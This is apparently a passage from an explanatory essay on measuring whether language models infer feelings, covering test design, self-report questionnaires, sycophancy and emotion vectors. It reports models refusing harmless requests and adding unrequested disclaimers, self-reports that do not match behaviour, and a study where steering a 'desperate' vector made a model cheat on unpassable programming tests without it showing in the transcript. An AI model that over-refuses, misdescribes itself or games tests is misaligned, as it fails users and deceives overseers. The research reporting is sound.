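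Even the extra loss when both demands are high may not mean much. Item response theory measures differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding the two separate losses on that scale gives a predicted score of 45% for the most demanding stories, and Model C's 40% is within sampling error of that.

### Does new information reveal a capacity or teach it?

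Suppose the researchers give Model A a note explaining what various sensations can mean, and its score on the simpler bodily stories rises from 61% to 89%. The model may already have been able to infer feelings and just lacked some facts, but it may also have learned how to infer them from the note, or the note may have made the inference unnecessary. The note could be like a sheet of formulas in a physics exam, where the student still has to know which one to use, or like a sheet of worked answers, which the student may only have to copy.

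Listing several causes of each sensation keeps the note from giving away the answer. Researchers can also give the note to Model B, which reasons poorly even about stories without bodily clues. If its score on the most demanding stories also rises sharply, the note is probably replacing some of the reasoning. A note of the same length about an unrelated subject would show whether extra text alone raises scores.

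Testing sensations that the note leaves out is also useful. If a note about throats also improves answers about sinking stomachs, it can't have supplied the facts about stomachs, so the model probably knew them already and only needed a reminder that sensations can be clues. It would then have failed originally because it didn't use what it knew.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem without teaching the model anything, by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, as Hu and Frank did with grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the same approach for a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format.

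Further training can show that a system without a body can learn the capacity, but not that the system already had it.

### New situations and people who lack the experience

Published tests may be in a model's training data. Lin advises against reusing well-known items word for word and suggests writing several versions of each item that mean the same thing but share little wording. If a model does much better on one version than another, it may be recalling text instead of using the capacity being tested.

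Researchers can also make the comparison between people and models fairer by inventing a sensation that neither has felt. For example, a story could describe an imaginary species whose ears go cold when its members are ashamed, then show one of them hiding a broken bowl just as its brother walks in. People and models would both learn about the sensation from the same sentence. A model that matches people on these stories but not on stories about tight throats can probably infer feelings but has trouble with human bodily sensations. If it does worse than people on both kinds of story, its lack of a human body is a weaker explanation.

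*Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (Stanford, 2025) describes a study in which more than 500 men with normal colour vision and over 150 colourblind men chose which of a dozen colours best matched various words, some of them invented. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, each question more than 100 times. For the made-up word "gricker", people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. The two groups of men agreed with each other more than either agreed with the model. The researchers concluded that even limited experience of colour helps people understand it.

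Including colourblind men makes this test more informative than comparing only people and a machine, but the conclusion isn't secure. Colourblind men see some colours and share many other experiences with men who have normal vision, and any of these could explain why the two groups agree. Testing people blind from birth would better show whether seeing colour matters. "Gricker" also has no correct colour, so a machine that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong.

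Asked which colour is the opposite of "math", people most often chose pink and GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. The researchers judged many of the model's answers to such questions nonsensical. However, these questions also require reversing an association, which may have been difficult for GPT-3.5 regardless of the subject.

### What wrong answers can show

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) shows that a poor score can have more than one explanation. In an n-back task, the respondent sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. An earlier study had concluded from GPT-3.5's poor results that its working memory holds about three items, much like a person's. But weak models' errors are often what we would expect if they were doing a different version of the task.

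For example, suppose the letters are B, K, P, K and the task is 3-back. The last K doesn't match the B three places earlier, but it matches the K two places earlier. A model that keeps calling such letters matches is probably following the 2-back rule, not forgetting letters. Weak models made these errors even after detailed instructions and demonstrations, so researchers can't assume that a respondent understands a task because it was explained well.

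Test designers can choose the wrong options so that different causes of failure lead to different errors. When Rosa's throat goes tight, the correct answer might be grief, and the wrong options a cold, boredom and irritation. A model that reasons well but doesn't know that grief can tighten the throat should mostly choose "a cold". A model whose errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options is more likely to be guessing. "Thirst" would be a poor option in the version where Rosa asks for water, because a respondent could choose it either by misreading the sensation or by believing her excuse.

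Researchers can then check whether people who lack a particular experience make the same errors as the model on the same items. Similar errors would be evidence that the model fails because it lacks that experience. If these people do well and the model doesn't, the missing experience can't fully explain the model's errors.

### Questionnaires written for models

Researchers can write new questionnaires about what language models do, instead of removing human experiences from existing ones. In June 2026, Juan Manuel Contreras published one in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Its 300 items cover behaviour such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. They use wording like "I tend to" instead of "I feel".

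Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and the same factors appeared when he analysed the two halves of the data separately.

He then compared these self-reports with 2,500 replies that the models wrote to everyday prompts. Three AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. People's ratings had a moderate average correlation with the AI judges' ratings (0.51), but a much lower one with the models' self-reports (0.09).

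For example, people's ratings of guardedness were fairly reliable but correlated −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6's own answers scored it as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but 25 models are too few to rule out a true correlation of zero.

These items don't presuppose a body or a childhood, so a missing human experience is a poor explanation for the gap. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves consistently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match that description. The format may also matter, since items that described a scenario ranked the models in a completely different order from direct statements about the same tendencies.

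Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Researchers who checked the self-reports only against AI judges might wrongly conclude that the questionnaire works.

### When self-reports predict behaviour

Another June 2026 study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, tested whether models' self-reports match their behaviour better when the questions are more specific. It asked 11 models about a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a game of risk. The models then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The table shows how strongly the self-reports correlated with behaviour.

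| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risky card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation in the same conversation was 0.40, similar to results for people. But a model in the same conversation can read its earlier answers and act accordingly, and the results for sycophancy suggest that this happened. The models described themselves fairly consistently across the two conditions, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other.

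For implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more stable but didn't produce a clearly positive correlation in any of the other nine models.

To predict how a model will behave in use, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend giving the questionnaire and the behavioral test in separate conversations. For example, an empathy questionnaire could include "When a user mentions a death, I intend to acknowledge it before giving advice", and a simulated user could then mention a death in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model might treat the questionnaire item as an instruction.

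### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can also look for a representation of an emotion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, including "desperate", "blissful" and "grief-stricken". The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, through things like actions, dialogue and physical sensations.

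The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

emotion vector = average activation for one emotion − average activation across emotions

The researchers also removed patterns common in neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and they can measure how far the model's activations point that way as it reads new text.

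To check that the vectors responded to more than individual words, the researchers varied the dose in a message from a user who says they feel great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and would like more. When the dose rose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing, even though the user still claimed to feel great.

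#### Changing the representation

The next step is steering, which tests whether a representation affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if a direction in the model's activations separates two emotions, pushing the activations along it may shift the output towards one of them.

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they moved from suppressing the "desperate" vector to strengthening it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the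 steered model cheated with no sign of desperation in its text, so someone reading only the transcript would have missed the vector's influence.

The same methods could help explain a wrong answer about Rosa. If the "grief-stricken" vector is active when she folds up the letter but not when her throat goes tight, that would fit a missing experience. If it is active in both cases and the model still answers "a cold", the model apparently represents grief but doesn't use it in the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors wouldn't be ideal for this, because the stories used to derive them included physical sensations. Researchers could instead derive a vector from stories without bodily clues and test whether such clues activate it.

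However, an active representation doesn't necessarily affect the answer. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied two small Qwen models that classified tweets as positive or negative. A simple classifier using only the models' emotion directions got 89% and 91% of the tweets right. Yet removing those directions from the models lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions with a similar overall effect on the activations. On film reviews, the extra loss was even smaller and wasn't statistically significant. The models clearly contained information about emotion, but they may have depended on it very little.

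Other evidence suggests that emotion vectors aren't unique to Claude. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined their arrangement in a Gemma model, but used stories written by Claude and didn't test steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reported effects in the expected direction in all nine small models it tested. The effect sizes varied enormously, largely because the models' activations are distributed differently, so they don't show which model represents emotion most strongly.

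#### Why this doesn't show feeling

An author can keep track of a character's grief, and let it shape the dialogue, without grieving. The vectors seem to work similarly. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same ones respond to the emotions of the user, the AI assistant and fictional characters. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones for the vectors to influence.

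None of this proves that the model feels nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a language model can look back at earlier text, so a lasting internal state may be the wrong thing to look for. They leave open whether the model has subjective experience. Showing that a representation of grief helps the model work out what Rosa feels is enough for cognitive empathy, but a test of affective empathy would still face the question of whether the model feels anything.

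### Keeping a comparison with people

A test written for AI systems can make comparisons with people impossible. Contreras's questionnaire can't show whether a model is more guarded than a doctor, because many of its items make no sense for a doctor. This is a problem if a hospital wants to know which of them communicates better with patients.

Matched stories avoid much of this drawback because people can take the same test. Researchers can compare how much bodily clues lower each respondent's score, and use the stories without such clues as anchor items. Prunty and colleagues also expect people could answer selected items from their collection, which would put people and AI systems on the same scales, but they haven't yet tested people this way.

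Some comparisons don't need a shared questionnaire. Raters could judge doctors' and models' replies to the same patients without knowing who wrote each reply. This would show whose replies are more guarded, but not why.

### Capacity and fitness for use

If a widow tells a chatbot that her throat has been tight since the funeral and it gives her advice about colds, she has no reason to care whether the mistake came from a missing capacity or a missing human experience. A chatbot that often makes such mistakes shouldn't be advising bereaved people.

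The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. If the chatbot is like Model A, its developers can give it information about bodily signs of grief, or have a person handle messages that mention them. Neither change will help much if the chatbot is like Model B, which misreads complicated situations of every kind. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system with predictable failures can be easier to use safely than a more capable one whose failures are unpredictable.

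A test of whether a model can infer feelings should therefore separate out the bodily clues, while a test of whether it is fit to talk to bereaved people should include them as often as real users mention them. Suppose Model A reads 92% of ordinary messages correctly and 61% of those with bodily clues. Its overall accuracy is about 90% if 5% of messages contain such clues and about 83% if 30% do, so it is less fit for the job in the second case, although its capacity is the same.

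Most jobs also need several capacities. Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees, who chose the five most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the five capabilities that each activity needed most. The researchers combined these weights with AI systems' estimated capabilities to score how suitable each system was.

A system's overall score for a job depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a job depends equally on planning and social cognition, and a system scores 9 on planning and 1 on social cognition. The ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean, which Prunty and colleagues use, is the square root of 9 × 1, or 3. If the weakest capability limits the whole job, as it might on a bereavement helpline, the score should be 1.

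Prunty and colleagues treat their scores as a way to choose which systems to try out. The scores can be used to compare systems, but not to tell whether any is good enough for the job. An employer can use an aptitude test to draw up a shortlist, but usually still puts the new hire on probation. A helpline would likewise need a supervised trial, with staff ready to step in when the chatbot misreads a caller.
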